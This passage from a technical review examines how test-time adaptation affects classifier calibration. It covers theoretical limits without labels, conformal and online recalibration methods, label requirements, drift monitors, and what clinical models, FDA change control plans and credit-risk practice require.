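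Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold without labels, by raising it if the perturbations have little effect and lowering it if they often change the predicted class. On ImageNet-C, the copies almost never reached 90% agreement at the default threshold, and on CIFAR-100-C they fell short of that in about three quarters of the batches. Taken literally, the advice means lowering the threshold on both data sets, but a threshold of 1% gives a higher ECE on both.

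EATA-C appears less sensitive than Tent to the learning rate and number of steps. When these varied, Tent's accuracy with a ViT on Gaussian noise fell as low as 1%, whereas EATA-C's consistency loss remained stable. But Tan and colleagues compared layer-skipping rates for the sub-network on Gaussian noise from ImageNet-C, then used 0.2 for their other ImageNet tests. Someone deploying the method on unlabelled hospital scans could not repeat that comparison, because measuring accuracy and ECE requires labels.

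An operator could instead choose the setting at which average confidence matches an accuracy estimate from AETTA or from agreement between models, but this would again depend on the assumptions behind those estimates. A few labelled images from the stream would give a direct check.

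## What can be guaranteed, and at what cost in labels?

Suppose a model receives identical unlabelled images in two places, but the correct answers differ, so its accuracy is 90% in one and 60% in the other. A method without labels computes confidence only from the images and the model, so average confidence is the same in both places. If that average is 75%, it is 15 points too low in one and 15 points too high in the other, and any other value is further off in at least one of them. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it is at least 15 points in at least one place. The same holds for an adapting model, because identical images produce identical updates.

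### Assumptions that restore an answer

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knew everything about the labeled source data and the deployment inputs could determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if assumptions about the shift left a single possible p(y | x), the probability of each class given an input. Knowing p(y | x) would also reveal the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier. It follows that no estimator works for every kind of shift.

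Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough to recalibrate a model without labels from deployment. Under covariate shift, an engineer can reweight labelled source examples, as TransCal does, provided that every kind of input in deployment also occurs in the source data (overlap). Under label shift, the engineer can estimate how common each class has become from the unlabelled deployment data.

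The two assumptions can lead to different answers for the same data. In this simplified version of an example by Garg and colleagues, half the road users in the source data are pedestrians and half are cyclists. A crude classifier predicts "pedestrian" whenever an outline is narrow, as it is for 90% of pedestrians and 20% of cyclists. On the source data, the classifier's accuracy is 85%, and 55% of outlines are narrow. In deployment, the share of narrow outlines rises to 76%.

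- Under label shift, 80% of the road users must now be pedestrians, because 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. Accuracy rises to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%.
- Under covariate shift, a narrow outline is still a pedestrian 82% of the time and a wide one a cyclist 89% of the time. Accuracy falls to 0.76 × 82% + 0.24 × 89%, or about 83.5%.

An operator cannot tell from the unlabelled images which figure is right. With independent reasons to assume label shift, the operator can use a method such as the one in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025), which estimates the class frequencies as the stream arrives and corrects the model's probabilities to match.

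Garg and colleagues also offer a practical estimator, average thresholded confidence. If a model is right on 90% of the source images, they set a confidence threshold that 10% of those images fall below. If 25% of the predictions in deployment fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 75%. In their tests on fixed models, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. If the model adapts, however, sharpening would lift predictions above an unchanged threshold and raise the estimate without correcting any errors.

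### Sets of classes instead of probabilities

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that does not depend on how well calibrated the model is. It outputs a set of classes and promises that the set contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the standard procedure, which works as follows for a classifier:

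1. The engineer takes 99 labelled images that the model did not train on and computes a score for each, for example 1 minus the probability of the true class.
2. The 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new image, the set includes every class whose score is at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 15%.

With probabilities of 66.5% for pedestrian, 24.5% for cyclist and 9% for car, the set is pedestrian and cyclist.

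The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 calibration images and the new image is equally probable. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This coverage is an average over images, and may be lower for difficult images and higher for easy ones. It also does not make the 66.5% for "pedestrian" a calibrated probability.

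Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, and adaptation can break it again. On source data, the two-class classifier from the three-stage example, with its temperature of 2, gives the second class 12% and is right 88% of the time. A cutoff for 90% coverage must include the second class, so every set contains both classes. In fog, before adaptation, the second class gets 18%, so the sets still contain both classes and coverage does not fall. Adaptation then sharpens the predictions, and the second class gets only 5%. The sets shrink to the predicted class, and coverage drops to the model's accuracy, 78%.

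Even if the engineer recomputes the calibration scores with the adapted model, a new score may not be equally likely to take every rank among them, because the model has learned from the stream but not from the calibration images.

Other repairs rely on the assumptions already described. Under covariate shift with overlap, weighting the calibration scores restores the guarantee exactly if the engineer knows how much more or less common each input has become. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that when the weights are estimated, coverage depends on their accuracy. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calibrates on the model's own labels for the new images and proves a lower limit on coverage when the features within each class have moved by no more than a known distance. The method reduced the loss of coverage on small-image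 benchmarks but produced larger prediction sets.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès replace the assumption about the data with feedback. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps a working miss rate α_t and changes it after every prediction:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ (α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the last set missed the true class and 0 otherwise. The target coverage for the next set is 1 − α_t.

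When the target miss rate and the working rate are both 10% and the step size is 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate to 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955. The next prediction set therefore has a target coverage of 90.45% instead of 90%, and may be slightly larger. A hit raises the working rate by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The share of misses must approach 10% in the long run, whatever the data. The proof places no restriction on how the model produces its scores, so it also holds if the model adapts. After T predictions, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

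(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α_1 is the initial working rate. With the values above, this is 181/T. Guaranteeing a long-run coverage within 5 points of the target takes 3,620 predictions, each followed by its label. A step size of 0.05 reduces this to 380 but makes the size of the sets fluctuate more.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the standard one because it holds only on average over the stream. For example, coverage of 60% on 100 foggy images and 100% on 300 clear ones averages to 90%. The rule can also reach its target by including every possible class for a while after a run of misses. It still produces sets of classes rather than calibrated probabilities.

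Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, which is soon known. They compared it with a version that fixed the working rate at 10%. On four stocks, chosen from 12 because the fixed version clearly failed on them, the adaptive version's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the variation expected by chance. During the 2008 financial crisis, the fixed version failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version continued to work.

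### Recalibrating as labels arrive

Labels can also correct the probabilities themselves. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, update a correction for two-class models after every label:

corrected probability = sigmoid(a × log-odds + b)

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal the margin in a two-class model. With b = 0, the formula is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. The adapted model in the three-stage example needs a temperature of 4.7, so a should be about 0.21. After each label, the method moves a and b in a direction that lowers NLL.

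Its guarantee compares it with the best single pair (a, b) chosen after seeing the whole stream, where a² + b² is at most 1. This limit allows every temperature of 1 or more. After T labels, the method's total NLL exceeds that of the best pair by at most 25.4 ln T + 1, which is 0.18 per prediction after 1,000 labels and 0.024 after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of scores between 1% and 99%, so it should also hold for an adapting model, although Gupta and Ramdas tested fixed ones.

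The best fixed pair may itself be badly calibrated, especially if the right temperature changes during the stream. The method therefore adds "calibeating", which sorts the corrected forecasts into bins and learns from the outcomes in each. In its simpler form, if 85% of earlier forecasts between 70% and 80% came true, the next forecast in that bin becomes 85%. This version doesn't guarantee calibration, because an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome could make the event happen only when the forecast is 50% or lower. The same strategy would defeat any forecaster that doesn't use randomness.

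A version that randomizes between neighbouring values does have a guarantee against such an opponent. With bins of width ε, its expected calibration error after T labels is at most ε/2 + 2/(ε√T). For bins 10 points wide, this bound is 25% after 10,000 labels and 10% after 160,000. A guarantee that holds for every possible sequence therefore requires many labels, though ordinary data are less adversarial than the worst case it covers.

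Gupta and Ramdas trained random forests on four public data sets and created drift by reordering the data, for instance by sorting a bank's customers roughly by age. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than a fixed correction or one refitted at intervals, and adding the simpler version of calibeating, which uses past averages, gave the lowest error. In a simulated stream whose inputs shifted so far that the model's predictions became the opposite of the truth, online Platt scaling learned to reverse them, which temperature scaling cannot do.

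*Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) tests recalibration on a stream similar to the example of the two places. The stream repeats 2,000 images 100 times, and a random process changes some of the labels from the midpoint on. The images and the model's predictions stay the same, so the change can't be detected from unlabelled data. Recalibrating with labels slightly improved the Brier score over the whole stream.

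Late labels are less useful. In the forecasting experiments of *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026), accuracy got worse as the delay grew, because the labels described conditions that had already passed. Missing labels can bias an evaluation if the checked cases are not typical. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) simulates a stream in which 23.4% of the labels never arrive. Using only the checked cases underestimated recall, the share of positive cases that a model finds, by 47.3 points. Filling in the missing outcomes with probabilities from online Platt scaling reduced the error to 0.8 points. The simulation's rules determined which cases were checked, so the result may not hold for audits that choose cases using information the model lacks.

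### How many labels it takes

Estimating an accuracy a to within d, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / d²

independent labels. For an accuracy of 80% and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246. Checking calibration is more expensive than checking accuracy. To find out whether predictions made at about 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, an operator needs 246 labels for those predictions alone. If they make up a tenth of the stream, a random sample has to be ten times as large.

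| Margin of error | Labels for overall accuracy of 80% | Random labels to check a bin with 10% of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 246 | 2,460 |
| 2 points | 1,537 | 15,370 |
| 1 point | 6,147 | 61,470 |

All these figures assume a fixed model, a fixed distribution and independent images. If a car's camera produces frames in runs of ten, and the model is either right on all ten or wrong on all ten, 246 independent observations require 2,460 frames.

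A change in the distribution requires new labels. If an operator wants separate estimates for clear weather, rain, fog, snow and night, each condition needs 246 labels, for a total of 1,230. If only the model changes, the operator can run the updated model on the images already labelled, because an image's correct label does not depend on the model. This works only while those images still represent the stream, and the result may be too favourable if the model has adapted to them.

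The formula relies on a normal approximation and assumes a single check. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound without the approximation, √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted probability of error and n is the number of labels. With this bound, a one-sided limit within 5 percentage points of the measured error rate takes 600 labels at 95% confidence. Continuous checking takes more, because each look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm.

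The method needs fewer true labels because it combines them with many synthetic labels from another model. Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the synthetic labels on 10% of 1,000 unlabelled images. On 50 images with true labels, it disagrees with the synthetic labels 12% of the time but is wrong 24% of the time, so the synthetic labels understate its error by 12 percentage points. Adding this difference to the 10% gives an estimated error of 22%. The estimate is correct on average however bad the synthetic labels are, but accurate ones reduce its random variation, so an alarm can come earlier. The method needs some true labels at every step, for images sampled at random from the current stream.

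### Betting on a change in entropy

Between labels, an operator can still watch for signs of a shift. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) introduces POEM, which tests by betting whether the entropies of the predictions have the same distribution as on source data. POEM first records the source model's entropies on unlabelled source images. It then gives each new prediction a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of source entropies that are no higher than its own entropy. Without a shift, all ranks are equally likely.

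The bet starts with one unit of toy money. Each prediction multiplies the wealth by

1 + ε (u − 0.5)

where ε, between −2 and 2, is chosen beforehand from earlier results. With ε = 1, a rank of 0.8 multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a rank of 0.3 multiplies it by 0.8. If the claim is true, the bet is fair, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the stream. If every rank is 0.8, it reaches 20 after 12 predictions.

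POEM uses the same bet to set a target for adaptation. It replaces the rank u by

ũ = ε u² / 2 + (1 − ε/2) u

and updates the normalization parameters to bring the prediction's entropy closer to the source entropy with rank ũ. With ε = 1, a rank of 0.8 becomes 0.72, so entropy falls. If the entropies have become too low and ε is −1, a rank of 0.2 becomes 0.28 and entropy rises. Unlike entropy minimization, then, the objective has a natural stopping point. Bar and colleagues also leave out images with high entropy and give the remaining ones more weight the lower their entropy is.

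On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, POEM raised a ViT's accuracy from 51.65% to 67.36%, compared with 64.14% for EATA. On a ResNet-50, the two methods had about the same accuracy (38.90% for POEM and 38.63% for EATA). On ordinary ImageNet images, which have no shift to adapt to, POEM hardly changed the ViT's ECE, while the entropy-minimizing methods tended to increase it.

That result supports calibration when there is no shift, but matching entropies does not guarantee calibration under shift. If a calibrated source model is right on 85% of clean images and adaptation recovers only 67% accuracy on corrupted ones, restoring the original entropies would return confidence to roughly 85%, about 18 points too high. Bar and colleagues assume that the shift does not change the relation between images and labels. They also warn that a change in class frequencies alone can trigger unnecessary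 adaptation.

Work from 2026 addresses several weaknesses of betting tests:

- An early loss delays a later alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that with a constant bet, the delay grows in proportion to the time before the shift. With ε fixed at 1, wealth typically shrinks by about 4.4% per unshifted image. After 1,000 such images, it takes about 184 predictions with a rank of 0.8 to reach 20, instead of 12. POEM limits the loss by keeping ε near zero when nothing has changed.
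- E-detectors avoid most of this delay by starting a new bet with fresh money at every step, as *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) explains. They control only the average time to a false alarm. With an alarm threshold of 10,000, this is at least 10,000 steps.
- POEM treats the distribution of source entropies as known, although it estimates it from a sample. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) constructs a bet that stays fair when only a finite reference sample is available.

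Adaptation itself creates another problem because POEM bets on the adapted model's entropies. Its wealth stops growing once these match the source entropies, whether or not accuracy has recovered. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in time-series forecasting with a monitor that uses the adapted model's errors. Adaptation absorbed a lasting change within one forecast period, but a frozen copy's errors stayed high and could still reveal the change. For a classifier, this suggests running the source model alongside the adapted one and monitoring its entropies too, which requires an extra pass per image.

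The false-alarm guarantee of Han and colleagues' monitor assumes exchangeable scores, but successive 96-step forecasts share 95 of their outcomes. In their simulations without any change, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Consecutive video frames could similarly cause false alarms for an entropy bet, because one crowded street produces a long run of high entropies.

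### Monitoring the error rate

A model's entropy can change without the model making more errors. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) therefore tracks the adapting model's error rate, averaged over the stream so far. The method raises an alarm when a lower bound on this rate exceeds an upper bound on the source model's error rate by more than a set tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

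Without labels, the lower limit on the error rate comes from the share of doubtful predictions, those with confidence below a threshold. Suppose that on labelled source images, 5% of all predictions are doubtful but correct. If 45% of the predictions in the stream are doubtful, the error rate should be at least about 40%, before a deduction for random variation. This assumes that, averaged over the stream, the share of predictions that are doubtful but correct is at most the 5% from the source data plus the share that are confident but wrong.

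The assumption does not require the model's confidence to be calibrated. To allow for sharpening, Schirmer and colleagues run each updated model on the same 1,000 labelled source images and choose a new threshold. When the assumption holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, 20% in their experiments.

There is no corresponding guarantee that the monitor will detect a failure. Confident errors make the assumption easier to satisfy, but they do not count as doubtful, so the lower limit falls further below the true error rate. In the example with two places, the monitor would behave identically in both. If the threshold marks few predictions as doubtful, the monitor would raise no alarm even in the place where 40% of predictions are wrong.

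It did detect the failures on the tested shifts. On ImageNet-C with the strongest Gaussian noise, it raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method. It correctly raised none on unshifted ImageNet images or on satellite images whose error rate rose slowly but stayed within the tolerance. It also caught a collapse that the researchers provoked with a very high learning rate, probably because a collapsed model is wrong about most source images too, so the new threshold marks nearly every prediction as doubtful.

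The confidence-based alarm failed under severe shift for methods that adapt only the last layer, until the researchers replaced confidence with the distance to the nearest class prototype. The assumption held most of the time in most tests, but verifying it requires a labelled stream. The researchers also caution that detection may come too late where a missed failure does much more harm than a false alarm.

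Monitors that use outcomes can test calibration directly. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes PITMonitor, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Ordinary drift detectors often limit that probability only within a window of data. With a 5% chance per window, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent windows is 64%.

### Hostile test inputs

Someone who sends misleading inputs to a fixed model can cause errors on those inputs. If the model adapts, the same inputs can also change its parameters or stored examples, which can affect later predictions for other people. In methods that compute statistics from a batch, misleading inputs can immediately affect predictions for the other images in that batch. The attacker needs no access to the labels or the training data, since the model adapts to whatever inputs it receives.

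Monitors differ in what they can detect. A test of the source model's entropies can reveal inputs that are unusual for that model, but not hostile inputs whose entropies look normal. A monitor based on uncertain predictions can miss an attack that makes the model confidently wrong. Regularly testing the adapted model on trusted, labelled source images would reveal broad damage, but perhaps not damage limited to a new condition such as fog. Random, correctly labelled samples from the stream provide the most direct evidence, but only after enough errors have accumulated. The guarantee for randomized recalibration holds even if an opponent chooses the outcomes, but it also requires the reported labels to be true.

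An automatic response to an alarm can itself cause harm. Han and colleagues corrupted 1%, 5% or 10% of the feedback to their forecasting models with spikes, shifts in level or frozen values, which imitate faults rather than a deliberate attack. Some of the protective responses they tested acted too often on clean data, failed under sustained corruption, or reproduced the runaway errors they were meant to prevent. Operators therefore have to test both the alarm and the response it triggers, such as a reset to the source model.

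## What do healthcare and finance require?

Clinics and lenders base decisions on the probability a model predicts. A clinic compares it with a treatment threshold, and a lender multiplies it by a sum of money, so a small error in a small probability can change what they do. A few points of overconfidence are tolerable in a program that sorts holiday photographs, because its users only look at the predicted class.

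### Decisions that depend on the number

Suppose a clinic gives a preventive drug to patients whose risk of a stroke is above 10%. This threshold is right if the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have a stroke is nine times the harm of treating one who would not. For a patient with risk p, the expected net benefit, in units of that harm, is 9p − (1 − p), which is zero at 10%. If the model reports a risk of 12% for a group whose true risk is 7%, the clinic treats them all, expecting a net benefit of 0.20 per patient, but causes a net harm of 0.30.

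A model can rank every patient correctly and still place the whole group on the wrong side of the threshold. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a review of AI for antimicrobial resistance, distinguishes uses that need calibration from uses that do not. An uncalibrated model can still rank patients for review, or work at a fixed cut-off if researchers have measured its sensitivity and specificity there on outside data. It cannot support a threshold that assumes a predicted 30% means a 30% risk. If the model adapts, even the fixed cut-off becomes doubtful, because each update can move patients across it.

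A lender's expected loss is the exposure (the amount owed) times the probability of default times the loss given default, which is the share of the exposure that the lender loses when a borrower defaults. If a $500 million loan book has a 3% probability of default and a loss given default of 40%, the expected loss is $6 million. If the model predicts a 2% probability instead, the lender expects to lose $4 million, which is a third too little. It will also set its interest rates too low, because covering defaults takes 1.2% of the amount lent rather than 0.8%.

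Both examples concern rare events, for which sharpening lowers the stated risk. Most borrowers will not default, so the predicted class is "no default", and higher confidence in that class means a lower probability of default. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.12 turns a true default risk of 3% into a reported 2%. Confidence rises from 97% to 98%, so ECE is 1 point, which would look excellent in any of the image benchmarks. In the clinic, multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 turns a true risk of 12% into a reported 4.8%, and a patient who needs the drug does not get it.

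### Clinical models after deployment

Clinical models can lose calibration without adapting. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after deployment. The models, their input definitions and their decision thresholds did not change, and each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

The study measures ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event receives a higher predicted risk than one who does not. To measure calibration, it predicts the observed outcomes from the model's log-odds, using the same kind of formula as online Platt scaling. Ideally, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme, and a negative intercept suggests that they are too high. Each table cell gives the values at validation,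 in the first six months of use, and after that.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 |
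| 30-day outcome from scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 |

If the ward system's slope and intercept come from a single fit, patients it later scored at 8% had a true risk of about 11%, and those it scored at 50% had a true risk of about 41%. A ward using a 10% threshold would miss the first group.

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration slipped before ranking did. The evidence is good for the ward and sepsis systems, where AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months while the calibration slope fell by 0.13. It is weaker for the system that uses scans, which had the largest overall fall in AUROC and the smallest fall in slope. In the first six months, that system's confidence intervals for both measures still overlapped with those from validation.

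The decline in calibration was more strongly associated with changes in hospital routine than with changes in the patients. Missing inputs had standardized coefficients between −0.21 and −0.42 across the four systems, compared with −0.03 to −0.06 for patient demographics. On the wards, the missing inputs were often recent vital signs or laboratory results that had not yet arrived. These associations come from one organization and don't establish the cause. They suggest a limit on adaptation, because updating a model's parameters can't supply a missing test result. However, an operator can count missing inputs without waiting for outcomes.

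*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which uses a registry of Silesian intensive care units from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. Under level drift, predicted risks become too high or too low overall, but the model still weights its inputs correctly, so a new intercept is enough. Under structural drift, the weights become wrong and the model needs re-estimation. In the registry, the calibration slopes stayed close to 1 and only the intercept moved, even though 15 of 37 adjusted associations between risk factors and death differed significantly between eras, a possible sign of structural drift. The individual changes apparently partly cancelled out. In Kopanitsa's four systems, by contrast, the intercept moved and the slope also fell.

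The same distinction applies when a model moves to a new hospital. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, had data from two cities where the complication occurred in 2.4% and 9.7% of patients. The researchers corrected the model by changing only the intercept. If only the frequency differs (label shift), moving from the lower rate to the higher one adds 1.47 to every patient's log-odds, which raises a 5% risk to 19%. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction, because it moves risks above and below 50% in opposite directions.

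*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports on a thyroid cancer model that kept an AUROC of nearly 0.90 at a new site but needed more than a new intercept. Its calibration slope there was 0.304, and it predicted about 1.6 times as many events as occurred.

Regular retraining on labelled data can improve calibration. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated this on several years of real data. The model had an ECE of 3.1% and a calibration intercept of 0.034 when retrained weekly, compared with 5.2% and 0.321 without retraining. This supports updating a model with labels but isn't evidence for updating without them. An emergency department gets labels quickly because it soon knows whether it has admitted a child.

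*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical prediction models, found few studies that tracked a model for more than 12 months. It reports an impression that calibration commonly deteriorates over one to three years, but also cites a study in which calibration slopes stayed stable for about three years.

Clinical labels can also mislead, because they partly reflect what doctors did with the predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 patients, and they all receive a treatment that halves it. Ten of them have the event, so recalibrating on these outcomes will lower the predicted risk to 10%. If the clinic treats only patients whose predicted risk is above 12%, it will leave the next 100 similar patients untreated, and 20 of them will have the event.

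### Adaptation on medical images

There is little direct evidence of how test-time adaptation affects calibration on medical images. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026), a benchmark on pathology images, reports that researchers usually judge adaptation methods by accuracy and report calibration less often. It also found that a method can keep a model's explanations stable while its calibration gets worse. A pathologist therefore can't tell whether an adapted model's confidence is still right by checking that it highlights the same parts of an image.

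Calibrators for medical scans have the same weakness as those for photographs. *CARD* (2026) covers segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel of an MRI scan. Some earlier methods it describes compute a temperature for each prediction from the entropy or the full set of logits. Another measures how the logits change with brightness or contrast. It uses source data to fit the relation between these changes and the model's errors, and *CARD* points out that this relation may not hold once a hospital acquires its scans differently.

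Screening adds a difficulty that doesn't appear in balanced benchmarks. Suppose 200 of 10,000 scans show cancer. With batches of 64, about 27% contain no cancer, and nearly all of the entropy gradient comes from healthy patients. If the model collapses and calls every scan healthy with nearly 100% confidence, its accuracy is 98% and its ECE only 2%, but it misses all 200 cancers. A hospital would have to check the model's sensitivity and its calibration for patients near the decision threshold, because overall ECE would not reveal the failure.

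### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, later changes that follow it need no new submission.

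Section 515C is binding law, but the FDA's advice on how to write a plan is not. The FDA published this advice in December 2024 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* and issued the current version, under the same title, in August 2025. In both versions, a plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

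An authorized plan legally binds the manufacturer. In the 2024 text, the FDA warns that deviating from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which exposes the manufacturer to measures such as seizure. The device must also keep its original intended use.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a patient monitor that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. If the retrained model passes that test, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. If the model turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission before advertising this ability, because the plan did not cover it.

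The 2024 text explicitly includes devices whose software changes the model automatically, a process the FDA also calls continuous learning. These changes may differ between hospitals and may happen continuously during use. The FDA says it will consider plans for such changes, notes that these plans are more complex, and suggests limiting what the automatic updates may do.

However, the recommended tests are hard to reconcile with a method such as Tent:

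- Each change should be specific, and the manufacturer should be able to verify and validate it.
- The manufacturer should fix the acceptance criteria in advance and test each modified device on representative data that played no part in its development. The data need a reference standard, meaning the best available determination of each patient's true condition.
- The tests should compare the modified device with both the original and the last modified version.
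- If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not implement the change.

With batches of 64, a hospital that takes 640 scans a day would produce ten new versions of the model daily, and each would go into use before anybody had tested it. A manufacturer might treat the update rule as the planned change, test it in advance, and set boundaries to keep the results within a safe range. Such boundaries can limit the damage, but none that depends only on the images can ensure accuracy or calibration, as the earlier example of two places with identical images showed.

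Three restricted designs would fit better, although the FDA does not propose them. In the first, a copy of the model adapts in the background while an unchanged model serves patients. The manufacturer tests the copy at intervals on labelled scans and releases it only if it passes, so the deployed model changes occasionally instead of continuously. The test scans must come from the conditions to which the copy has adapted, so the manufacturer has to keep paying for new labels. It also can't reuse the same scans indefinitely, because it would gradually learn what passes. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias from such repeated testing.

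Alternatively, the plan could list fixed normalization statistics for each type of scanner, which the manufacturer has tested beforehand. The device would select among them without learning anything on its own. The FDA cites support for new makes and models of imaging equipment as an example of a suitable planned change. On ImageNet-C, updating the statistics alone gave better calibration than full Tent, so this design might keep much of the benefit of adaptation.

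The third design restores the source model after every image, as MEMO and TPT do. The same image is then always processed the same way, apart from any random alterations, so the manufacturer could arguably test the whole procedure before release as a fixed algorithm. This removes the problem of untested versions but not the overconfidence, since both methods made their models badly calibrated.

In each case, the manufacturer would have to include calibration in its acceptance criteria. The FDA leaves it to the manufacturer to propose and justify the performance metrics. In the patient monitor example, the criteria are sensitivity and false alarms. An update could meet both criteria and still change a 12% risk estimate to 4.8%, if the manufacturer adjusted the alarm threshold to compensate.

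### Calibrating default probabilities

Lenders calibrate by counting defaults. A lender sorts its borrowers into grades by score. If a grade has 10,000 borrowers at the start of the year and 300 default within 12 months, its default rate for that year is 3%. The lender averages these yearly rates over a longer period and uses the average as the grade's probability of default.

This long-run average can differ greatly from the rate in a given year. If the yearly rates are 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 1%, the average is 2%, which would be far too low as a forecast for the fourth year. A lender setting this month's interest rates may want the forecast, while banks calculating how much capital to hold generally use the long-run average. A model that adapts to current conditions could move closer to one target and away from the other, so "calibrated" has no clear meaning until the lender chooses between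 them.

The outcomes arrive late. A lender that makes a loan in October 2026 won't know until October 2027 whether the borrower defaults within a year. If the model that scored the loan updates itself every day, it will have changed 365 times by then. Estimating a default rate of 3% to within one percentage point takes about 1,120 independent loans, by the formula used earlier for accuracy. A lender that grants 100 loans a day would have only those 100 loans, with about three defaults, to judge each version.

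The lender can pool the versions by running the newest one on old applications whose outcomes it knows. But these outcomes reflect the economy of a year or more ago, and they are not independent, since a recession affects many borrowers at once. The lender also has no outcomes for applicants it turned down.

Changes in the economy also may not show up in loan applications. Suppose interest rates rise and increase monthly payments, so the default rate among borrowers with the same income, savings and debts goes from 2% to 3%. A model that learns only from inputs cannot detect this change, which is called concept shift. If the model minimizes entropy, it will probably lower its risk estimates further, because most of them are already far below 50%.

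Nam and colleagues list finance, healthcare and driving as fields where poor calibration under adaptation is a critical problem, but they tested their methods on corrupted photographs, so their results may not carry over to credit data. Many credit models are logistic regressions or decision trees, which have no normalization layers for Tent to adapt. Gupta and Ramdas's experiments include bank data, which is closer to lending data, but their method learns from labels and corrects a fixed model.

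### What bank supervisors expect

In April 2026, three US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced their main guidance on models. Their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes SR 11-7, which had been in place since 2011. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

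The Federal Reserve says the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors may still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

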